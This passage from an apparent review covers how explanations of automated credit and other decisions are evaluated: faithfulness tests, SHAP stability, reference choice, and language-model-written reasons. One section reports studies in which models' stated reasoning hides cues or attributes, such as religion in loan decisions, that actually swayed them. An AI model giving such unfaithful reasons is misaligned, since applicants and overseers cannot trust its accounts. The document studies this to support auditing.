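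For the real data, Katakam used ROAR, which averages the attributions into one overall ranking, blanks out the top inputs, retrains the model, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. All five methods scored within 0.01 of each other. He concludes that they identify comparably important inputs, but the test may be unable to distinguish them, and the results table has no random ranking that would settle the question. ROAR also can't show whether an explanation of an individual refusal is faithful, because it tests an averaged ranking on a retrained model that did not make the refusal.

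### A check for live systems

A company that makes thousands of decisions an hour needs something cheaper than retraining. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, proposes a check that could run on live traffic. The software blanks out each of the top inputs in turn, records how far the prediction moves, and compares these movements δ with the weights w that the explanation claimed:

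$$\text{consistency score} = \frac{r_s(w, \delta) + 1}{2}$$

Here $r_s$ is the rank correlation, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The check flags an explanation if the score is below 0.5 *and* blanking out the top-ranked input moves the prediction by less than 0.05.

The idea came from a risk-scoring system whose explanations, according to Pandey, repeatedly attributed decisions to geography when they were based on behaviour. Staff found the error when they changed the geography and the prediction hardly moved. To test the check, Pandey built an artificial risk model with weights of 0.55 for transaction speed, 0.35 for device age and 0.05 for geography. An explanation that ranked these features correctly scored 0.907, while one that put geography first scored 0.357. The check flagged the second explanation because blanking out geography moved the prediction by only 0.036.

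An explanation that put geography *second* scored 0.901 and passed. This matters for credit decisions, where letters usually give several reasons. The check flags an explanation only when the top-ranked input has almost no effect, so a program could name transaction speed first for everyone, list the other reasons at random, and pass wherever speed makes a difference. The check is reasonable for catching one gross error, and Pandey describes its thresholds as heuristic. He tested it only on synthetic data, so its false alarm rate on real traffic is unknown.

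The small lender would also have to decide whether "prediction" means the applicant's score or the refusal. The Shapley values for her score rank her delinquency first, and their consistency score is 0.11, far below the limit. The explanation still passes if the prediction is her score, because removing the delinquency lowers that score by 3 points. If the prediction is the refusal, removing the delinquency changes nothing, and the check rightly flags the explanation.

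## Whether the explanation stays the same: stability, agreement and the choice of reference

An attribution that passes a faithfulness test may still come out differently when the lender reruns the software, retrains the model or switches to another method, or when the next applicant has a slightly different record. Stability is how little the explanation changes in such cases. Each case needs its own test, because a change that is a fault in one may be correct in another.

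| What changes | What stays the same | A suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The run of the software | Applicant, model, method | Overlap of the top reasons |
| The model, through retraining | Applicant, method | Rank correlation |
| The applicant, slightly | Model, method | Explanation change divided by score change |
| The attribution method | Applicant, model | Cosine similarity |

The overlap of the top reasons is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on either. Two letters with three reasons each, of which they share two, overlap by 2/4, or 0.5. Rank correlation compares the whole order of the inputs and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For attributions φ and φ′ of records x and x′, the other two measures are

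$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\phi \cdot \phi'}{\|\phi\|\,\|\phi'\|} \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\|\phi - \phi'\|}{|s(x) - s(x')|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the attributions, which suits methods that report in different units.

### The same applicant, run twice

Suppose a lender refuses Alice a loan, and its explanation software lists the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons. Someone reruns the software on the same model and record, and the top three are now her savings, her checking account and her credit history, none of which were on the first list. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtained these two lists from a neural network trained on German credit data.

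Calculating a Shapley value requires scores for Alice with some of her inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with other people's values. Hwang and colleagues drew 100 people at random for each run, a sample size common in SHAP's tutorials, so the comparison group changed from run to run.

Alice's case is unusual. With the same type of network on the German data, an applicant's usual leading reason came first in about 96% of runs. On a larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it came first in only 70%, and two runs gave different leading reasons 42.9% of the time. A lender that relied on a single run on this dataset would be choosing the first reason partly at random. The distance between the attributions barely reflected these differences, and the share of pairs that exceeded a randomised benchmark rounded to 0%. This is because a tiny change can reorder inputs that have similar attribution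 values.

Some remedies make reruns agree without solving the underlying problem. If the lender fixes the random seed, every rerun will agree, but the choice of the hundred people is as arbitrary as before. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with a few typical profiles. Runs then agreed much better, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, between 78% and 90% of the explanations had a top three that differed from the full-data calculation by more than the benchmark. For a decision tree the figure was 89%, against 6% with random sampling. As they point out, the typical profiles define a different comparison, so the gap is not simply an error.

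For models built from decision trees, the lender can avoid the randomness by using TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got the same values each time.

Where randomness remains, a lender needs to know how many of the ranked reasons to trust. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, rerun the explanation many times, so that each input has a spread of values. The distance between two spreads p and q is

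$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top inputs whose spreads all lie at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues ran SHAP, LIME and two other methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, none of them about credit. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in every case on two datasets, in 96% of cases on a third and in 74% on the last.

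This measure can miss a tie between the last reason listed in a refusal letter and the first one left out. For the applicant with all four defects, the small lender's exact Shapley values are 3 for the delinquency (D), 2.5 for the inquiries (I), and 2 each for the short history (H) and high utilisation (U). The top three are clearly separated from each other, so k is 3, but H and U are tied, so either could be third. A lender that sends three reasons should also check that the third is separate from the fourth.

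### Retraining the model

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts to predict default. All used XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, with the same settings and different random seeds. For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values over all accounts and ranked the 79 inputs. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1:

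$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of inputs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's rank total and the average total. The result was 0.9775, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between pairs of models.

That figure is a poor guide to the reasons a customer would see. If the four leading inputs changed places at random with every retraining and the other 75 never moved, W would still be about 0.9999. The individual ranks are more informative. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, and a two-month payment delay in September came second in 93. The September bill came third in only 56. An input for the use of revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The order was steady again at the very bottom, but the input that always came last, an eight-month delay in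 April, applied to just two accounts.

Lin and Wang sensibly warn against relying on a high-ranked but unstable input in customer notices. But they don't test whether the reasons given to an individual customer stay the same after retraining, and an input that ranks in the middle overall could be the main reason for a particular customer. Their models also differed only in their random seeds, while a lender that retrains will usually have new data.

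Thackshanaramana compared attributions for individual cases across four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, keeping only the cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For some defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, XGBoost ranked prior convictions as the most important factor, while the logistic regression ranked age first.

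Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, for the logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model. When the study used LIME for both types, on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.08, although LIME's straight-line approximations could have narrowed it. The study also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models with different seeds, but these models were probably identical because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling.

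The proposed remedy is to compare several models' explanations of a case and send it to human review if their average correlation is below 0.5. In a test, another model agreed with the others 89% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. A lender could use this comparison while choosing a model. After that, disagreement with the models it didn't choose is no evidence against a faithful explanation of the chosen model, because two models can reject the same person for different reasons.

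### Nearly identical applicants

Early measures for similar applicants were based on the assumption that a small change in the record should barely change the explanation. According to Conti and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues objected that this takes for granted that the model treats similar records similarly. One alternative they proposed compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output. The ratio above is a simplified form of this comparison.

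The ratio can still be high when the explanations are correct. An applicant with H, U and D scores 7, and one with H, U and I scores 6.5. The scores differ by 0.5 and the attributions by 3.9, so the ratio is 7.8. Both attributions are exact, and they differ because the lender refused the two applicants for partly different reasons. The ratio is useful only for records with similar inputs, and these two differ in half of theirs.

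A correct explanation sometimes has to change sharply between two similar records. An applicant with a short history and a delinquency scores 3, all of it from the delinquency. If her utilisation rises just above the threshold for high, she scores 7, and her history's contribution goes from 0 to 2 although her history is the same. Software that smoothed out this change would misdescribe the model.

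Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, seem to mistake correct differences between applicants' explanations for instability. In their model of 32,581 loan applications, the more common sign for income's contribution applied to only 53% of the applicants they examined, which they liken to a coin flip. But those applicants had different incomes. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which serves as the reference, so income's contribution changes sign when income crosses the average. If about half the applicants earned more than the average, a faithful explanation would give a figure near 50%.

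### Different methods

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and called their finding the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

In later results on credit data, explanation methods agree somewhat better on which inputs matter than on their order. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, where choosing at random from the 17 inputs would give an overlap of about six. The Kendall correlation between the two orders was 0.43, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.18). *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, showed similar patterns across TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME for the duration and amount of German loans. However, the three methods did not always agree on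 whether an input counted for or against the applicant. This is worse than a disagreement about order, because one method would list as a reason for refusal something that another counts in the applicant's favour.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the question of which method is right usually "ill-posed", because the methods make different assumptions. That is persuasive for SHAP and LIME, since SHAP divides up a difference from a reference and LIME estimates the model's slope near the applicant. It is not persuasive for KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values when both use the same reference and fill in missing inputs the same way. They are then meant to calculate the same quantity, so any difference between them is an approximation error.

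The survey also cites the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that disagreement is unavoidable. This overstates the theorem, which limits what a user can infer from certain attributions. Two methods could agree perfectly and both be uninformative. Agreement therefore deserves less weight than it has in TRACE, since a correct SHAP explanation would score lower there if LIME failed.

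### Different references

The small lender has so far compared its applicant with someone who has no defects. Suppose it instead uses an approved applicant who also has a short history as the reference. This person also scores 0, so the gap is still 9.5, but the short history explains none of it because both people have one. Utilisation now adds its full 4 points in every order. The values become U 4, D 3, I 2.5 and H 0, and utilisation moves from joint last to first although the model and the applicant are unchanged.

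The size of this change depends on the metric. The two attributions have a cosine similarity of 0.86, which suggests good agreement, but their rank correlation is 0.11 and their top two reasons overlap by a third.

The lender approves 13 of the 16 possible profiles and could use any of them as the reference. Utilisation ranks first with four of these references, the short history with four, the delinquency with three and the inquiries with one. With the remaining reference, history and utilisation tie for first. Any of the four defects could therefore come first in the letter, and the values would add up exactly whichever reference the lender used.

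*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the usual choices of reference in software: a record of zeros, the population average or a sample of the training data. None of these represents the lender's standard for approval. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, because a refusal letter explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and should show the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. A letter based on that profile could list shortcomings the applicant didn't need to fix to qualify.

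The official commentary to Regulation B, the US rule on these notices, gives some support. It describes two ways to choose reasons but requires neither. One selects the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Both are simple to apply to a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. When factors have joint effects, one way to adapt these methods is to average the Shapley values over the comparison group, treating all profiles here as equally common.

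| Reference | H | U | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Short history only | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The three approved profiles nearest the cut-off | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 profiles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The three profiles nearest the cut-off all score 5.5. Comparing the applicant with them picks out H and U, the two defects that would each have reversed the refusal if removed alone. This is a good result for the near-line reference, but all three profiles include a delinquency and many inquiries, so those defects get no weight, even though clearing both together would also have reversed the refusal.

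Even among references near the approval cut-off, the choice can change the explanation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* tests two such references in simulated credit files, where the lender refuses the riskiest 20%. Both compare each refused applicant with 50 approved applicants just inside the cut-off. One uses 50 drawn at random, and the other uses the 50 that the model's decision trees most often group with the applicant. Switching between them changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing XGBoost with either of two similar programs, while keeping the references fixed, changed it for only 3% to 6%.

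One applicant in the simulation had an account at least 90 days overdue and used 53% of her card limit. The random references also used 53% on average, and about half had no delinquency, so delinquency was the leading reason, at 1.87 in log-odds, and revolving credit (her card limit, balance and utilisation) slightly favoured her. The similar references had all been delinquent and used only 27%. When she was compared with them, revolving credit became the leading reason, at 1.14, and delinquency fell to 0.61. This case was chosen for its unusually large shift, but in general, comparing an applicant with people who share her defect makes that defect count for less in the explanation. The first benchmark in the commentary seems closer to the random policy, since it averages over everyone near the passing score.

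### Why stability is still necessary

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, but it is useless. The fixed random list that gets the maximum score on the stability index of Sengupta and colleagues would also get a perfect result on every measure here, so high stability is not evidence about an explanation's content. Low stability is ambiguous, because the model itself may have changed or may really treat two similar people differently.

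If two applicants have identical files, and the model and reference policy are also the same, any difference in the reasons they receive comes from the explanation method, not from them or the decision. Acting on those reasons, one might spend a year building up her savings while the other asks for a smaller loan. Stability is therefore necessary for similar applicants to receive comparable reasons, though it doesn't show that the reasons are true. When applicants' records are close but not identical, the lender should be able to trace any difference in their reasons to a difference in their records.

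A lender that chooses the reference for comparison case by case can give identical applicants different reasons, even if its calculations are correct. It should decide how to choose references before it explains any refusals, and store the reference, random seed and model version with each explanation so that someone else can reproduce it.

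## Reasons written by language models

Even an exact and reproducible attribution is a list of numbers, and few applicants could do much with "utilisation: +2". A language model can turn the numbers into a paragraph. It can also read the application, make or recommend the decision, and write its own reasons. These two uses need different tests. If the paragraph is based on an attribution, anyone who has the attribution can check the paragraph against it. If the language model also decides, its paragraph may be the only explanation, and a tester has to find out by experiment what influenced the decision.

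In both uses, nearly every decision has a readable reason, because a language model will write one even when it has little to base it on. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had the model Gemma-4-31B explain refusals of public housing. With the eligibility rules in the prompt, nearly every explanation named facts that, if changed, could have reversed the refusal. Without the rules, the model still wrote explanations, but only 15% named such facts.

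### From attributions to prose

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tests the usual pipeline. A prediction model scores the applicant, and software calculates SHAP values and picks the three largest. A prompt then gives the language model those three values, a description of what SHAP values mean, the applicant's record, the averages among accepted applicants, and instructions for writing the explanation.

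Some errors occur before the language model writes anything. For the small lender's applicant with all four defects, cutting the list to three factors drops either her short history or her high utilisation, although the two are tied. The language model can then omit a factor, misstate a value, reverse the direction of an effect or add a cause. "Lower utilisation would have taken 2 points off your score" is a natural way to word her attribution, but it is false because her score would have fallen by 4.

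The averages in the prompt cause a less obvious problem. One explanation describes a German borrower's 48-month loan as "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants". Unless the SHAP values also use approved applicants as their reference, the explanation uses an average from one comparison to explain SHAP values from another.

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran five language models on 100 people with adverse predictions from each of four datasets, covering German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law school applicants. Some of the decisions were hypothetical, such as refusing promotion to an employee predicted to leave. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each explanation for comparison with the SHAP values. A hand check of 100 explanations found no extraction errors in 94.

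| Language model | Top three factors mentioned | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 99.6% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 94.3% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five would pass a check that the explanation mentions the right factors. The two small models fail mainly on direction, and the percentages in the table understate the problem. Of all reversals, 86% present a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for rejection. The small models did this to between 51% and 59% of helpful factors, so a coin toss would have done at least as well on those factors. In the German data, having no checking account counted in the borrower's favour, which is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini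 never described it correctly. It also wrote that Saudi employees with outside job offers "have had limited external offers". Other explanations described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past".

A lender can check whether a language model's written explanation reflects the SHAP values in its prompt by reversing the sign of one value. If the explanation stays the same, its account of that factor did not come from the SHAP value.

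### Different explanations for different people

After correcting for the number of tests, Van den Bulck and colleagues found 59 significant differences associated with social groups: 19 in accuracy, 34 in which facts the explanations mentioned, and 6 in tone. The prediction models had not used sex, race, age or health, but the language models were sometimes given these attributes. To trace the causes, they generated each explanation with the attributes shown, hidden, and changed to another value.

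The accuracy gaps came mainly from information in the employees' records other than gender or age. One to five years of work experience always helped Saudi employees, but GPT-4o mini's explanations presented it as hurting them in 37 of 39 cases. The share of women with that much experience was twice the share of men. As a result, the explanations gave the correct direction for the most important factor for 37% of women and 70% of men. Younger employees had a similar disadvantage, and relabelling them as older barely changed the accuracy of their explanations (34% to 32%). Hiding gender or age from the model would not fix this kind of error.

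Differences in content came mostly from the label itself, and they also appeared in the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role to 38% of explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut their share to 10%. Because explanations were limited to 250 words, the disclaimer could leave less room for other content. Non-white applicants' explanations mentioned 14.7% of the factors outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not.

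The differences in tone are harder to interpret. The tone of GPT-4.1's explanations averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys on a scale from −1 to 1, and relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. The scores are based on counts of positive and negative words from a list compiled for product reviews, so they are weak evidence of how a student would take the letter.

When protected attributes were hidden, the two most expensive models showed no significant difference between groups, although samples of 100 could be too small to detect minor differences. Accuracy here means agreement with SHAP, so an explanation that perfectly restated a misleading attribution would count as accurate.

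### The inserted-cue experiment

When the language model makes the decision, testers have no attribution to compare with its reasons, so the standard experiment creates a known influence. A tester asks a question and records the answer, then asks again with a cue added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. The tester keeps the cases in which the answer switches to match the cue and counts how often the stated reasoning acknowledges the cue.

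Much of this work concerns reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the best-known results from 2025, by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own test of 12 downloadable models on 498 exam questions gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Small gaps between models mean little, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

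The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the written steps mentioned the cue in 87.9% of the 10,506 cases where it influenced the model, but the final answer mentioned it in only 32.9%. A loan applicant would normally receive only the final answer, so a lender that quoted the higher figure would be describing text that applicants don't usually see.

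*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often eleven leading models credited a user's suggestion in their final answers. It counts a suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer, but gives it at most once in four reruns without the suggestion. Nine models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% and GPT-5 mini in 71%, but these higher rates are less impressive because the two models also credited suggestions that had made no difference, in 23% and 65% of cases respectively.

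The usual count misses that second kind of error. Zhou and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(\text{mention} \mid \text{influence}) + P(\text{no mention} \mid \text{no influence})\bigr]$$

Suppose a tester adds a postcode to 100 loan files, and the decision changes because of it in 20.

| The reasons mention the postcode in | Influential cases disclosed | Other cases correctly silent | Balanced accuracy |
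|---|---|---|---|
| every file | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| no file | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 12 of the 20 files and 8 of the other 80 | 60% | 90% | 75% |

A stock sentence such as "we considered all the information in your file, including your postcode" gets a perfect score on the usual count but 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing. The eleven models scored between 50% and 66%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar measure, the correlation between influence and mention. This correlation is 0.5 for the last row of the table and undefined for the other two rows, because the mention never varies in them.

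Training can improve these scores. Zhou and colleagues reran four small open models to test which of their answers depended on the added information, then trained each model to report the results for its own answers. Balanced accuracy rose to between 85% and 90% on new questions where the added information was a user's suggestion. It hardly improved when the information came in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and is probably where a lender would put its lending policy.

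In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in all 15 open models they tested. The models' written steps were less likely to record a decision to follow a user's preference when the preference came from a software lookup than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The preferences concerned matters such as political leaning, but credit reports and bank statements could reach a language model through the same kind of lookup.

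### Hiring, loans and advice

Exam questions have right answers, and loan files rarely contain a user's hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on tasks closer to real decisions in hiring, loans and university admissions. Its software proposes attributes that might affect decisions, writes two versions of each application that differ in the attribute, and compares the models' decisions. It reports an attribute if the decisions shift significantly and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

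All seven models had at least one such influence. In hiring, the shifts were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often than for those with a majority religion, over 2,500 applications, and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it refused one application by treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would find nothing wrong with it.

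The 12.4% is less precise than it looks because each version received only one response. Some of the flips may be due to chance, and in those cases leaving out religion was correct. Only the imbalance between the two directions shows that religion had an influence. The scoring is also generous because it counts a dismissal as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked on applicants' likely background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that statement would be false but could still count as disclosure.

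A tester can also check the reasons a model gives without planting a cue. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight model configurations match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and name the three facts about each client that mattered most. They changed each fact in turn to see whether the choice of adviser changed. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed fact had more effect than the weakest of the three named. Three facts picked at random from the 18 available would probably do far worse, so the stated reasons carried some information. Still, leaving out a more influential fact in more than half of cases is a serious fault for refusal letters that must give the principal reasons.

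Reading the reasons for signs of bias is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions and described the female versions in warmer terms. The warmer terms largely repeated adjectives that the researchers had added. When both versions had the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but rarely changed the wording. An auditor who searched the written reasons for gendered language could miss that salary gap.

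### In defence of stated reasons

Stated reasoning deserves more trust when a task is too hard to do without it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work arguing that on sufficiently complex tasks a model needs its written steps to reach the answer, which makes the steps worth monitoring. Some results fit this view. In the adviser test, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger fact in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% with the most reasoning, when strength was judged by which facts could sustain the choice alone. But many decisions about people are easy enough to make without written steps, such as the small lender's rule, which takes one addition.

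Even when the written steps affect the decision, they may not improve it. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) swapped the recorded sex in about 15,000 credit files across three models. The prediction of default changed in 1.1% of files when the models answered directly and in 7.9% when they reasoned first. Average differences between groups changed little and in no consistent direction, so long reasoning may amplify the effect of small wording changes in general, rather than of sex in particular.

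People's reasons are unreliable as well. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers handed participants a picture of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they had not made. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact from employers by 2.1 percentage points. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton writes in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that a loan officer does not know exactly how she weighed each factor, and that US credit law requires only the main reasons.

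That is a fair objection to demanding a complete account only from software, but it does not make a language model's account of its own decision adequate. Debevoise concedes that such an account "almost certainly won't be accurate". A lender also has less excuse for taking a model's stated reason on trust than an underwriter's, because it can run the model a thousand times with one fact changed, which would be impractical with a person.

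### Would acting on the reason work?

A true reason can still be useless to an applicant. In one of Arunkumar's cases, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible, but the explanation mentions only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be rejected again.

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every minimal set that guarantees the refusal. For the small lender's applicant, those sets are {H, U, D} and {H, U, I}. A letter passes if it cites her utilisation, or both the delinquency and the inquiries. A letter that cites only the delinquency fails, even though the delinquency added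 3 points to her score.

The test covered 20 language models and seven rule systems, including US food assistance, public housing and student aid. When a refusal had several possible reasons, the leading commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. When there were four or more independent reasons, the leading models averaged 84%. The cases were artificial, so these are not rates for real applicants.

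Checking whether the cited reasons were correct was no better than guessing at identifying explanations that showed how to get a request approved. Language models asked to judge correctness had much the same trouble, rating 84% to 89% of all explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. When Arunkumar asked them whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the best judge ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time, and the weakest of the three did so 67% of the time. An organisation would therefore have to check its judge against the actual rules before relying on it.

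A letter that cited every changeable fact in the file would always pass, so Arunkumar also reports the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason. A letter can also pass if it names the right fact but suggests the wrong change. When three open models had to specify the change, following their advice exactly worked in only 59% to 64% of the cases that passed.

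## Whether people understand it and decide better

Arunkumar's test checks whether following an explanation would reverse a refusal. Like nearly every measure so far, it does not require the applicant to read the explanation. People can still misunderstand an explanation that is faithful, stable and right about what to change. Researchers can only find out whether people understand one by running experiments with them, and the results depend heavily on what the experiments measure.

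### Four outcomes that can move separately

When a study reports that an explanation "worked" for its users, it may mean any of four things.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What can raise it when the explanation adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt clarity | People rate the explanation, or say whether they understand the system | Fluent wording or a familiar format |
| Tested understanding | People predict the system's output on new cases, or state its rule | A shortcut that happens to work on the test cases |
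| Confidence | People say how sure they are of their own decision | Any reason that supports the decision |
| Correct decisions | Researchers compare people's decisions with known answers | The model's prediction, if the comparison group does not see it |

Many studies also ask about trust, which is a rating of the system, while confidence concerns one's own judgement.

Even at the small lender, staff can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the model. Suppose they see the four-defect applicant's attribution (2 for a short history, 2 for high utilisation, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries) and treat the numbers as points that apply to everyone. The list is short and easy to read, and with it they would predict the right decision for 14 of the 16 possible profiles, or 88%. They would be wrong about the two profiles with a delinquency, many inquiries and just one of the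 other two defects. The staff would give these applicants 7.5 points and expect a refusal, but the model gives them 5.5 and the lender approves them.

That 88% is only seven points above the score someone would get by always answering "approved". The staff would also miss the joint effect of history and utilisation. A prediction test therefore needs a fair baseline, and it helps to ask people to state the rule as well.

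Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line charts and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI classified each chart by whether it had a local peak or a local trough. A highlighted region marked the part of the chart the AI had supposedly used, and it overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Each person practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more, half from each class, so guessing would score 50%.

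With fully correct highlights, people's predictions were 69% accurate on average, and 59% of people said they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, average accuracy fell to 54% and 53%, barely better than guessing, but the share of people who said they understood fell by only about a third, to 40% and 37%.

Even with correct highlights, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the charts correctly. Of those 23, 12 could name the rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none, although some may have known more than they could put into words. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, so the experiment does not establish whether a small gain in faithfulness would help anyone. It also had no group without highlights, so it cannot show how much the correct ones helped.

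The task resembles reading a feature attribution, since the highlight showed people where to look but not what to look for. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) makes a similar point about real systems. It ranks explanations on seven levels by how well they help a user make sense of a system, and puts lists of features at the lowest level. Higher levels include examples of the system's failures and tools for changing an input to see what happens.

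### How rarely researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the papers that test their methods with people. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 also contained a phrase such as "user interview" or "human feedback". The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method with people.

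The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. The search string leaves out "user study", one of the most common names for this kind of experiment, and it would miss any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, 20% of which included an evaluation with users. They argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%, which is fair, but 0.7% is too far from 20% to serve as an estimate.

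*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of experiments with human participants, included 229 full texts out of 26,290 records. That ratio mostly reflects how broad the search was and the review's criteria for including experiments, so it does not measure how often explanations are tested with people and cannot confirm the earlier count.

The quality of the 128 papers may be a bigger problem than their number. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously flawed alternative. At best, these questions measure how clear the explanations felt to participants.

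### Eight kinds of Shapley value, tested on fraud reviewers

The most relevant experiment for automated decisions comes from the University of Porto and Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to review cases as fraud or credit analysts do. The reviewers completed 3,735 reviews across five datasets, four of them public and one of real card payments from Feedzai's business.

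For each case, the screen showed the model's risk score and the raw data. Most cases also included an explanation, with a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The others had no explanation, as a control. The reviewer chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their own confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked any explanation as clear or confusing.

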